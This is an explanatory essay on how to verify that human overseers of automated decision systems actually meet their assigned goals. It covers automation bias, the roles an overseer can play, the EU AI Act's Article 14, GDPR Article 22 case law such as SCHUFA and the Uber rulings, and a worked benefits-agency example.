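# Verifying that a human overseer of automated decisions achieves the goal they were assigned

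## What is a human overseer, and what would it mean to verify one?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to monitor, review or correct a decision system's outputs. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks use them to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. The systems make mistakes, so many laws require a person somewhere in the procedure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use.

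A requirement of this kind is easier to write than to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI programming tools, reports that Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot perform the functions those policies prescribe. If he is right, many overseers satisfy the law without improving anything, and identifying them takes some work.

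### The process and the person in it

An automated decision process is a procedure in which software makes or recommends decisions about cases, with or without a person taking part. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.)

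In a benefits office, software might take in a claimant's income, rent and household size, apply its rules or compute a score, and output a result such as "pay" or "refuse". In some offices that output is the decision, while in others it goes to an official as a recommendation, and the official signs it. The EDPS warns against assuming that a signature means a human made the decision, because by the time the official sees the recommendation, the software has already determined which facts matter and what to infer from them.

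A human overseer is the person assigned to monitor, review or correct an automated system's outputs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) emphasise that an organisation has to deliberately assign particular people to oversight and train them for it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either subject-matter experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to spot AI failures.

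An overseer can act at several points in the process. Engineers call an arrangement "human in the loop" when a person must approve every output before it takes effect. A caseworker, for example, either accepts the system's recommendation or overrides it with a different decision. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, uses "human on the loop" for an arrangement in which a supervisor watches the system's aggregate behaviour. Outputs then take effect unless somebody steps in. In other systems, a person reviews a case only after a complaint, when the decision has already taken effect.

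An overseer's position limits what they can catch. Someone who approves each case has a chance to catch every error, but creates a very long queue. Someone watching a dashboard may notice that refusals doubled last month but never see the one family that the system wrongly refused. Review after a complaint reaches only the people who complain, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of good decisions. Organisations can combine these positions, and one person can hold more than one. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects the software's report on a single patient and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain the system.

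### Four claims that travel under one name

When an agency says its decisions are "subject to human oversight", it may mean that a person is present, can intervene, does intervene, or improves the results. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". This is an easy mistake to make because evidence of presence is much easier to get than evidence of judgment.

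A staff list, a job description, or a log entry with a name in it is enough to verify that an overseer was present, but not what they were doing. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver in the seat. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, as the EDPS recounts.

To verify that an overseer is able to intervene, an inspector has to examine the job itself. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the overseer needs enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An inspector can test for some of this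 by rejecting an output and watching whether the action goes ahead anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to its final effect, because an approval step may record only a click that could not have changed anything.

An overseer needs more than working controls. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. A test of the software would have shown only that the override function worked. To find the other problems, an inspector would have had to count cases per adviser and ask advisers what happened to colleagues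 who disagreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a design principle that overriding the system should not harm the career of someone whose employer measures throughput.

The evidence that an overseer actually intervenes is a record of overrides, preferably with reasons. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, shows why formal authority to intervene is not enough evidence. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), had both the power and the understanding to overrule the system. But many processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume.

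If an operator never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero, this shows, given enough cases, that the review is catching nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that generative models write and test, says that such an operator "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This slightly overstates the case, because an operator might read everything with care and still miss every error if the errors are subtle. Frequent overrides don't prove that a review works, either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that a high correction rate does not by itself mean desirable oversight. Some of the corrections may replace right answers with wrong ones.

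Showing that an overseer improves results requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case, established independently of both the system and the overseer. It also requires a comparison with what would have happened had the system decided alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how such a test could work. Overseers monitor a system for a set period, and researchers assess whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The paper contrasts this with a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has received training and that a stop button exists. These items are at best evidence about what the overseer is able to do.

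Ground truth is not always available. An investigator can look up whether a claimant's income was under a threshold, but there may be no such answer to whether a set of decisions was fair because, as Langer and colleagues observe, fairness has several definitions and no decision process can satisfy all of them at once.

Each of the four claims implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. If an overseer improves the results by correcting cases, then the overseer must have intervened, been able to intervene, and been present. The stronger claims also cost more to verify, from checking a staff list to running a study with trained researchers, so an organisation that chooses its own evidence will probably offer proof of presence and ability.

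### "Meaningful" and "effective"

The EDPS defines two adjectives common in this debate. Oversight is "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It is "effective" when a person's involvement actually improves outcomes, through less harm, fairer treatment, and decisions that are sounder, more reliable and easier to hold someone to account for. The EDPS adopts these definitions only for its own document and disclaims any legal interpretation, so they do not establish what a court would accept as meaningful human involvement. Laws use that standard, in varying words, to separate real review from a formality.

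Both definitions require oversight to improve decisions, so a conscientious reviewer who reads every file for a year and makes no decision better meets neither. That seems right for "effective" but demanding for "meaningful", since one could reasonably hold that a review was genuine even if it was useless. On the EDPS's wording, it is hard to think of oversight that would meet one definition but not the other.

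Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms, but they define an effective overseer as a person who has the power, knowledge, self-control and intentions listed above. An inspector can examine most of those conditions before the first case arrives, but can examine improvement only once there are results. Meeting the conditions gives good reason to expect that a person will reduce harm, but that expectation can be wrong, for instance when the errors are harder to see than anyone assumed. Two years later, Gaube and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, instead assessed effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Verification needs this stricter sense, in which oversight is effective when it improves results, measured against its assigned goal.

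### Why capable people approve wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that this bias produces errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. It occurs in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. The EDPS reports that radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

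The 2010 review also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is awkward for the AI Act, which relies on enabling overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. The EDPS is more hopeful, citing research in which trainees who experienced real system failures showed less automation bias afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because training can reduce the bias without eliminating it, but together they mean that a training certificate is weak evidence of how the trained person performs. Performance may also change with time on the job, so an overseer who did well in the first month could do much worse by the twelfth. Spatola reports from his own experiments that systems that give people direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which then left them less able to detect even obvious errors.

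People can also make the opposite error, overriding accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Automation bias gets more attention, perhaps because it makes the overseer look unnecessary.

Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them. It doesn't require bias in the software's favor, since even a reviewer who thinks the software is terrible will rubber-stamp if the queue is long enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, reports that when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, the institution keeps running and reviewers go on approving and reporting the same throughput. Some approve in batches with little or no examination, and others rely on the applicant's reputation instead of the content. *LAAF* adds another cause, output so fluent that nothing in it prompts a second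 look.

### A benefits agency with 10,000 claims

Suppose that a benefits agency's system makes recommendations on 10,000 claims, and that 500 of the recommendations are wrong. The system error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any human review, is 5 percent. A reviewer sees every recommendation and can accept or override it. The ground truth for a claim is what a full and independent investigation would find. A real agency would not know at the start that 500 recommendations were wrong, and the reviewer does not know which ones are.

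A careful reviewer of one of these claims opens the file, compares the payslips with the declared income, works out the entitlement and agrees with the recommendation, while a careless one agrees without opening the file. In both cases, the agency's database records an approval with a name and a date. Because most recommendations are right, the careful reviewer also agrees with most of them, so a long run of approvals does not show that a reviewer is careless. Wrong recommendations do not always distinguish the two either, because a careful reviewer who overlooks a well-hidden error leaves the same entry as someone who never looked.

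An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. Nobody can tell from the figure alone which reading is right, and almost anyone who examines oversight from outside faces the same problem.

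More detailed records help somewhat. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied code review at a company that had set out to double its output with AI tools. The share of proposed code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent, while the share approved without any comment stayed at roughly half. The fall in comments is a bad sign, but the silent approvals are hard to interpret because some of those reviewers may have read every line and found nothing to say.

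*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that they cannot simply agree with it. In the benefits agency, the careful reviewer would then leave a calculated entitlement for each of the 10,000 claims, and the careless one would have to make them up. Even then, a match between reviewer and system does not show that either is right, because both can be wrong about the same claim. What counts as wrong depends on what the agency asked the reviewer to achieve.

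## What goal has the overseer been given?

The benefits agency might want its reviewer to reduce miscalculated payments, to explain refusals to claimants, or to be the person it names to the minister when something goes wrong. A reviewer could do well at one of these and badly at the others, so an evaluator can't tell whether the review works without knowing which one the agency wanted. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely state what they want that person to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, and one person can hold several at once.

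### Nine roles and what success would look like

The most obvious role is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The reviewers may not account for the whole gap, since the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Success in this role means fewer wrong decisions, which an auditor can observe wherever someone can establish what the right decision was.

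Crootof and colleagues identify two other kinds of correction. An overseer may adjust an output that is reasonable in general but wrong for one person. For example, software may estimate a treatment's risk by assuming that the patient will accept a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. To check whether the overseer succeeded, an auditor needs facts the software never had, so the case file alone is not enough. An overseer may also correct bias, for example in facial recognition, which makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men. Success would be a smaller gap between groups. As Gaube and colleagues point out, monitoring fairness between groups requires data from many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one claim at a time is unlikely to notice the problem.

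In a resilience role, the overseer takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions. They succeed if they keep the damage small. Serious malfunctions are rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence of how well the overseer would do, and simulations are a better test. For example, Boeing began to require simulator training for the 737 Max after simulator tests showed pilots using the wrong procedures in emergencies involving its flight-control software.

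A person can also be useful because they are slow. For instance, regulators could require human approval of each high-frequency trade to reduce the advantage of trading at machine speed. This "friction" role is the easiest of the nine to verify because it only requires measuring the delay, though that measurement doesn't show whether the delay prevents any harm.

When an overseer's goal is to give reasons, an auditor can easily confirm that each refused claimant received an explanation, but it is harder to confirm that the explanation matches how the system reached its result. Crootof and colleagues warn that the explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding an official might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the official's reasons are inaccurate,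 so an auditor who relied on a survey of claimants' trust could wrongly conclude that the official had achieved the goal.

Whether an overseer has protected dignity depends on which argument about dignity one accepts. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect by being human, so it is enough to show that a person filled the role. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person must do something for the individual, such as consider their circumstances or let them contest the decision. An evaluator can at least check whether claimants had the opportunity to contest it.

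Accountability means that somebody answers for the result. This is fair if the person had the power, information, judgment and time to decide. Otherwise the person is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs blame for events they could not control. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing steering display had left the helmsmen unaware of which station was steering. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Finding out whether an overseer could have prevented a harm requires examining their job, not just the record of who was blamed.

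Two roles require only that a person be present, which payroll records can verify. A "stand-in" shows that the authorities have done something about automation, and a "warm body" keeps a job that software might have taken. The last role is an interface, such as a tax adviser who enters a client's details into a program and explains the result. A supervisor can test that work by comparing the entries with the client's documents.

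Organisations sometimes claim one role for an overseer while wanting another. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. An inspector can compare the stated role with the powers that come with it. An overseer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs insight into the system but not the power to change it. Legal risks can also deter overseers from using their powers. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before prescribing controlled drugs. The company behind the score insists that it does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. An evaluator who counted corrections would find few, and might mistake the doctors' fear of prosecution for inattention.

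### "Prevent or minimise"

Article 14(2) of the EU's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, states that the aim of human oversight is to "prevent or minimise" the risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when a high-risk system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft of this provision as a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals, and thought these goals were so vague that verifying them might be nearly impossible. They hoped later drafts would fix this, but the final wording is almost the same.

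Health, safety and fundamental rights cover most of the ways an official decision can affect a person. In the benefits office, these could include a wrongful refusal, an unequal error rate between groups, or an intrusive demand for bank statements. Springlex's annotated copy of *Article 14 Human oversight* gives the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so counting errors is not enough. A reviewer could halve the number of errors by catching small miscalculations and still miss the few refusals that leave a family with no income.

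It is also unclear how much reduction is enough. Read literally, "minimise" would require the agency to keep hiring reviewers as long as each new one would catch another error. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that a similar phrase in the draft's risk management rules was unworkable because it required developers to reduce remaining risks "as far as possible". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act through proportionality and a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop when further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Article 14(3) supports this reading, since it requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Lawyers can use these principles to argue about a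 threshold, but the principles don't set one. In Michigan, the error rate was less than half as high with human review, but nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings were still wrong.

Any claim of reduction also needs a comparison. If officials working without software would make 800 errors in 10,000 claims, the software alone 500, and the software with a reviewer 600, then adding the reviewer looks like a success compared with the manual process but a failure compared with the software alone. Article 14(2) of the Act applies "in particular" to risks that persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems. This suggests, but does not settle, that the comparison should be with the same system with every other safeguard in place and no overseer. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), still ask whether the benchmark for human involvement in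 EU law is decision quality and error rates or "something else entirely".

An overseer's goals can also conflict. A reviewer who asks for more documents may prevent wrongful refusals, but delays payments and intrudes on claimants' privacy. Article 14(2) does not rank health, safety and rights. Crootof and colleagues ask how one overseer's view of a contested idea such as "fairness" could make a decision legitimate when other people would define fairness differently. In practice, developers and the committees that write technical standards make many of these choices. Developers must identify the oversight measures before they sell the system. StandICT.eu, a European project on standardisation, describes a standard for managing AI risks under which defining the acceptable remaining risk is a key task.

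Regulators have had little occasion to settle any of this. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission's draft guidelines, which Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), concern which systems count as high-risk. Lawmakers were more precise about remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can easily check whether this procedure was followed, but two people can follow it and still confirm a wrong match.

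### Handover, error detection and synergy

Even if everyone agreed on which harm oversight should reduce, "effective" could still mean quite different things. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm.

In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The benefits software might pass on claims from self-employed people whose income doesn't fit its rules, and the agency would then test whether officials decide those claims correctly. The officials don't have to notice problems with the other claims, but they need to understand the situation in time to act, which a badly designed system can make impossible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, in which the car first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

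Error detection is more demanding because the overseer isn't told which outputs are wrong and has to identify them, then decide whether to override them. Gaube and colleagues say that success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether the available interventions work.

Synergy also requires the overseer to leave enough correct outputs alone that the person and the system together do better than either would separately. Suppose the reviewer with 600 errors corrects 300 of the software's 500 wrong recommendations but also replaces 400 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The reviewer has detected most of the software's errors, but the 200 they missed and the 400 they introduced add up to 600, which is 100 more than the agency would have made by using the software alone.

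An agency shouldn't automatically choose the most demanding goal. If the software outperforms officials on nearly every kind of claim, synergy may be unachievable while a reliable handover is still worthwhile. But evidence of a reliable handover doesn't show that the reviewer improves decisions in general.

### What the design of the loop rules out

Some goals are unreachable no matter how good the overseer is. To show this, Chiodo and colleagues use the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the program *T* is the software with its workflow, and the oracle is a function *f* that represents the overseer's answers. Together they form the whole decision process, written *T*<sup>*f*</sup>.

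Many questions that software puts to people make no difference. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a "real query" only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and they don't count the option of stopping the machine with no output at all. They then distinguish three designs by the number of real queries:

- In **trivial monitoring** there are none. The person can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect it, so *T* computes the same function whoever is watching.
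- In **endpoint action** there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In **involved interaction** there is more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction that is not a many-one reduction.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, the role is endpoint action. If the driver helps plan the trip from the first decision about where to go, the role is involved interaction.

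In the benefits office, an official who can only block a recommendation can stop a wrong refusal from taking effect but cannot correct a wrong amount, so this official cannot achieve a goal of accurate payments. Accuracy becomes possible if the official can enter a different decision. Chiodo and colleagues argue that protecting rights takes more than this, because a person who sees only the final output of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether it infringed anyone's rights. If the software prompts the official with questions along the way, the official can exclude an irrelevant factor such as religion before it affects the result. Their argument is theoretical and seems too strong for simple benefit claims, where an official can recalculate the entitlement from payslips even if the software is opaque. It is more convincing for a prediction of fraud, which nobody can work out from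 payslips.

The formal account describes what is possible in principle, which can be more than people can manage. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) options, but nobody could choose sensibly from a list that long.

A design can also make one goal easier to achieve and another harder. According to Chiodo and colleagues, when the software asks the overseer more questions, a result is easier to explain, but it is harder to determine whose contribution caused a failure, which is bad for accountability. More questions also make the overseer harder to test. Under trivial monitoring, an evaluator can see what the software would have decided alone. Under involved interaction, there may be no such decision, because the software cannot finish without the person's answers. The evaluator then has to choose another baseline,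 such as officials working without the software.

The goals an overseer can have also depend on when they review decisions. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone who reviews logs after the event can change only future decisions. An official who reads last week's refusals therefore cannot have the goal of making sure that no eligible family misses this month's rent.

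### Rewriting the reviewer's goal

Suppose that the reviewer's job description says to "ensure that automated recommendations respect claimants' rights". No result would show that the reviewer had failed to do this. Before the agency can write a goal that the reviewer can fail, it has to choose a role for the reviewer and a design that permits that role. In this example, the role is error correction, and the reviewer sees every recommendation before it takes effect and can replace it.

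Suppose also that 300 of the 500 wrong recommendations would refuse people who are eligible, and that the other 200 would pay people who are not. The agency could then write:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agency refuses a claimant who is eligible. |
| Measure | Wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims after review, estimated by independent investigators who reopen a random sample. |
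| Baseline | Wrongful refusals on the same claims if the agency had followed every recommendation (here, 300). |
| Threshold | At least 60 percent fewer wrongful refusals than the baseline (here, at most 120), with no increase in wrongful payments (here, at most 200). |
| Period | Each six months, assessed separately. |

The goal limits wrongful payments because a reviewer could otherwise eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everybody. Results are assessed separately for each half-year so that good results in the first can't hide bad results in the second. The 60 percent figure is a judgement about how much harm the agency will tolerate and how much review it will pay for, and a named person has to take responsibility for it.

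The agency also has to decide how many claims the investigators will reopen. If they reopen 1,000 of the 10,000, they can expect to find about 30 wrongful refusals among the software's recommendations. If 12 of those remain after review and the reviewer has added none, the reduction is exactly 60 percent, but with numbers this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 40 to about 75 percent. Investigators would learn more from the same amount of work by concentrating on refusals and taking a smaller sample of payments.

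This goal is much narrower than "rights". A case counts as a success if the claimant gets the correct decision, even after a humiliating interview. If the agency also cares about how officials treat people, it needs a separate goal and separate evidence for that.

### Should the law leave the goal open?

There is a reasonable case for vague legal goals. The AI Act covers very different systems, and a count of wrongful refusals would be meaningless for an automated insulin pump, one of four applications on which Gaube and colleagues tested a template for planning oversight. The human's role also varies. Crootof and colleagues note that a defendant awaiting sentence may well have a claim, based on dignity, to a human decision, but that no such claim arises when the target is an incoming missile.

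A requirement that oversight be effective is also easier to adapt to new technology than a requirement that a human check every output. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. It proposes "anticipatory" oversight, in which people set limits on the system's actions in advance. The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14, and that if reacting to outputs is not effective enough on its own, the existing requirement of effectiveness already obliges developers to design for anticipatory oversight.

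These are good reasons to keep the 60 percent out of the statute, but they don't rule out requiring someone to write it down. The agency knows its claimants and software, and can revise its specification when either changes. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators who don't want to prescribe a role for the human could require whoever designs or operates the system to declare one. They also suggest lighter scrutiny for those who defend their answer well and fines for those who refuse to answer. The template from Gaube and colleagues has entries for the purpose, goals, measurable outcomes and risks of oversight. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that each of the two overseers would leave the work to the other.

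American railway regulation shows how specific rules can be when people agree on the harm to prevent. Designers of train-control systems must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time and use no more than seven colours in their displays. Crootof and colleagues concede that such costly regulation may be harder to justify where lives are not at stake. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later check whether they were accurate. This rule would transfer more easily to other fields, because a benefits agency and a hospital could both follow it even if they used entirely different thresholds.

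An organisation that sets its own goal can set an easy one. If the agency already knows that its reviewers prevent 40 percent of wrongful refusals, it can set the threshold at 35 percent. A regulator would therefore have to see both the specification and the agency's existing results before the first six months begin.

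## What do laws and courts accept as proof that human review is real?

Laws on human review mostly concern the reviewer's powers and behaviour, and an organisation can satisfy most of them without knowing whether the review prevents any errors. If the agency has promised at most 120 wrongful refusals in 10,000 claims and a refused claimant takes it to court, the judge will probably never ask whether the agency kept that promise.

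The table sorts five legal regimes by what an organisation must show: that a person is present, that they can intervene, that they really examine cases (conduct), or that decisions turn out better (results). Presence alone is not enough under any of the five regimes.

| Law | What the organisation has to show | Kind of proof | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Someone with authority and competence considered the case and influenced the decision | Ability and conduct | Since May 2018 |
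| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system, and have the competence, training and support to do so | Ability | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Conduct | Since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Someone can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Ability and conduct | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
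| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Overseers are competent and protected, and the platform regularly evaluates how automated decisions affect workers | Ability, and the effects of decisions | National laws due by December 2026 |

### The GDPR and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene afterwards.

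The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process, because the prohibition doesn't apply when a human really takes part in the decision. A bank that pays someone to confirm loan refusals therefore has an interest in overstating that person's role. European regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines known as WP251. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' two central points, that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than a "token gesture".

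Under WP251, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the regulators still regard the decision as solely automated.

These criteria don't measure whether review makes decisions more accurate. The benefits reviewer who corrected 300 wrong recommendations and wrongly changed 400 correct ones would pass easily, having examined the files and changed 700 outcomes. This makes more sense if Article 22 is meant to give people a human decision, whether or not that decision is more accurate.

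Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far, and at what stage, a human takes part in a decision. They should do this in a data protection impact assessment, which is an organisation's analysis of the risks of handling personal data, usually written before the handling begins. The assessment is good evidence of the planned review process, but not of what reviewers do in practice.

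### When a credit score decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision even though the bank had the last word. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

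The Dutch government told the national parliament that, on this reading, Article 22 can apply even when a human makes the final decision, provided the outcome depends mainly on the score. Article 22 can therefore still cover SCHUFA's score when a lender's employee is present and formally free to approve the loan.

This ruling rested on little evidence. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the EU court relied on the German court's statement that an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. In such proceedings, the national court establishes the facts and the EU court interprets EU law, so the EU judges never had to examine how loan officers work or what else they consider.

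As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement with the score can't distinguish careful officers from careless ones. It has more weight in law, because the test in *OQ v Land Hessen* is how much the score influences the outcome, and a near-perfect match is at least some evidence of influence. A lender would need more than a job description to rebut that evidence. Files showing that officers weighed other information, and sometimes lent to people with low scores, would be much more persuasive.

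The court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses 99 percent of applicants with low scores probably meets the test, and one that refuses half of them probably doesn't, but it is unclear where the threshold lies between them.

### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's software or its staff had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom the company had accused of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers lost significant income without any personal contact. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court rejected this defence and found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

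A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, and the disagreement between the two courts shows how much depends on the detail a judge demands. Uber could name a team that investigated suspected fraud, which proved presence and perhaps ability. But the reviewers worked remotely, in Kraków, and did not hear the drivers before deciding. A driver accused of needless detours might have had a good explanation, such as a closed road, that a reviewer couldn't weigh without asking. Notes showing that a reviewer had compared the route with the driver's explanation would have been evidence of conduct.

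Drivers can't produce such notes themselves, because the company holds them. According to Eurofound, the court also ruled that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information drivers need to understand an algorithmic decision. Without that part of the ruling, a company could claim its review was genuine and keep secret everything that might show otherwise.

A larger case followed in 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data protection authority, explains that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some deactivations. Suspected fraud had led to temporary deactivation, and low customer ratings to temporary or permanent deactivation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection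 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. (The Board brings together Europe's national regulators and is separate from the EDPS.)

If the regulator's findings are correct, this case is simpler than the 2023 one because there was no human review to assess. Uber disputes some of the facts. According to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. If a court finds that employees did take part, it will have to consider, as the Amsterdam judges did, whether their involvement mattered.

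### What the Dutch regulator looks for

Organisations cannot learn how to carry out a good review from the word "symbolic", which only describes a bad one. The Dutch authority has tried to explain how in a guide. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, published the final version that July.

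One useful test in the draft is whether reviewers can consider anything that the software did not. Suppose that software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer who can see the calendar may notice a dentist's appointment, but one who sees only the flag has little to add. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if there is no room for such judgements. An inspector can check this by sitting next to a reviewer and looking at the screen. The authority does not assume that more information is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and extra questions can burden the person concerned.

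The draft also explains the gap between formal and practical authority well. In one example, a manager receives an automatic warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct it. In Poland's employment service, a trainer reportedly warned advisers not to change the software's profiles "because the Ministry will check it". An auditor reading the documents would find that both the manager and the advisers had a right to intervene.

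The guide cites an Austrian administrative ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not accept an algorithm's results uncritically. Such training is proof of the reviewers' ability. For evidence closer to their conduct and results, the authority suggests counting overrides and deliberately showing reviewers misleading outputs, though it treats an override count only as a starting point for further investigation.

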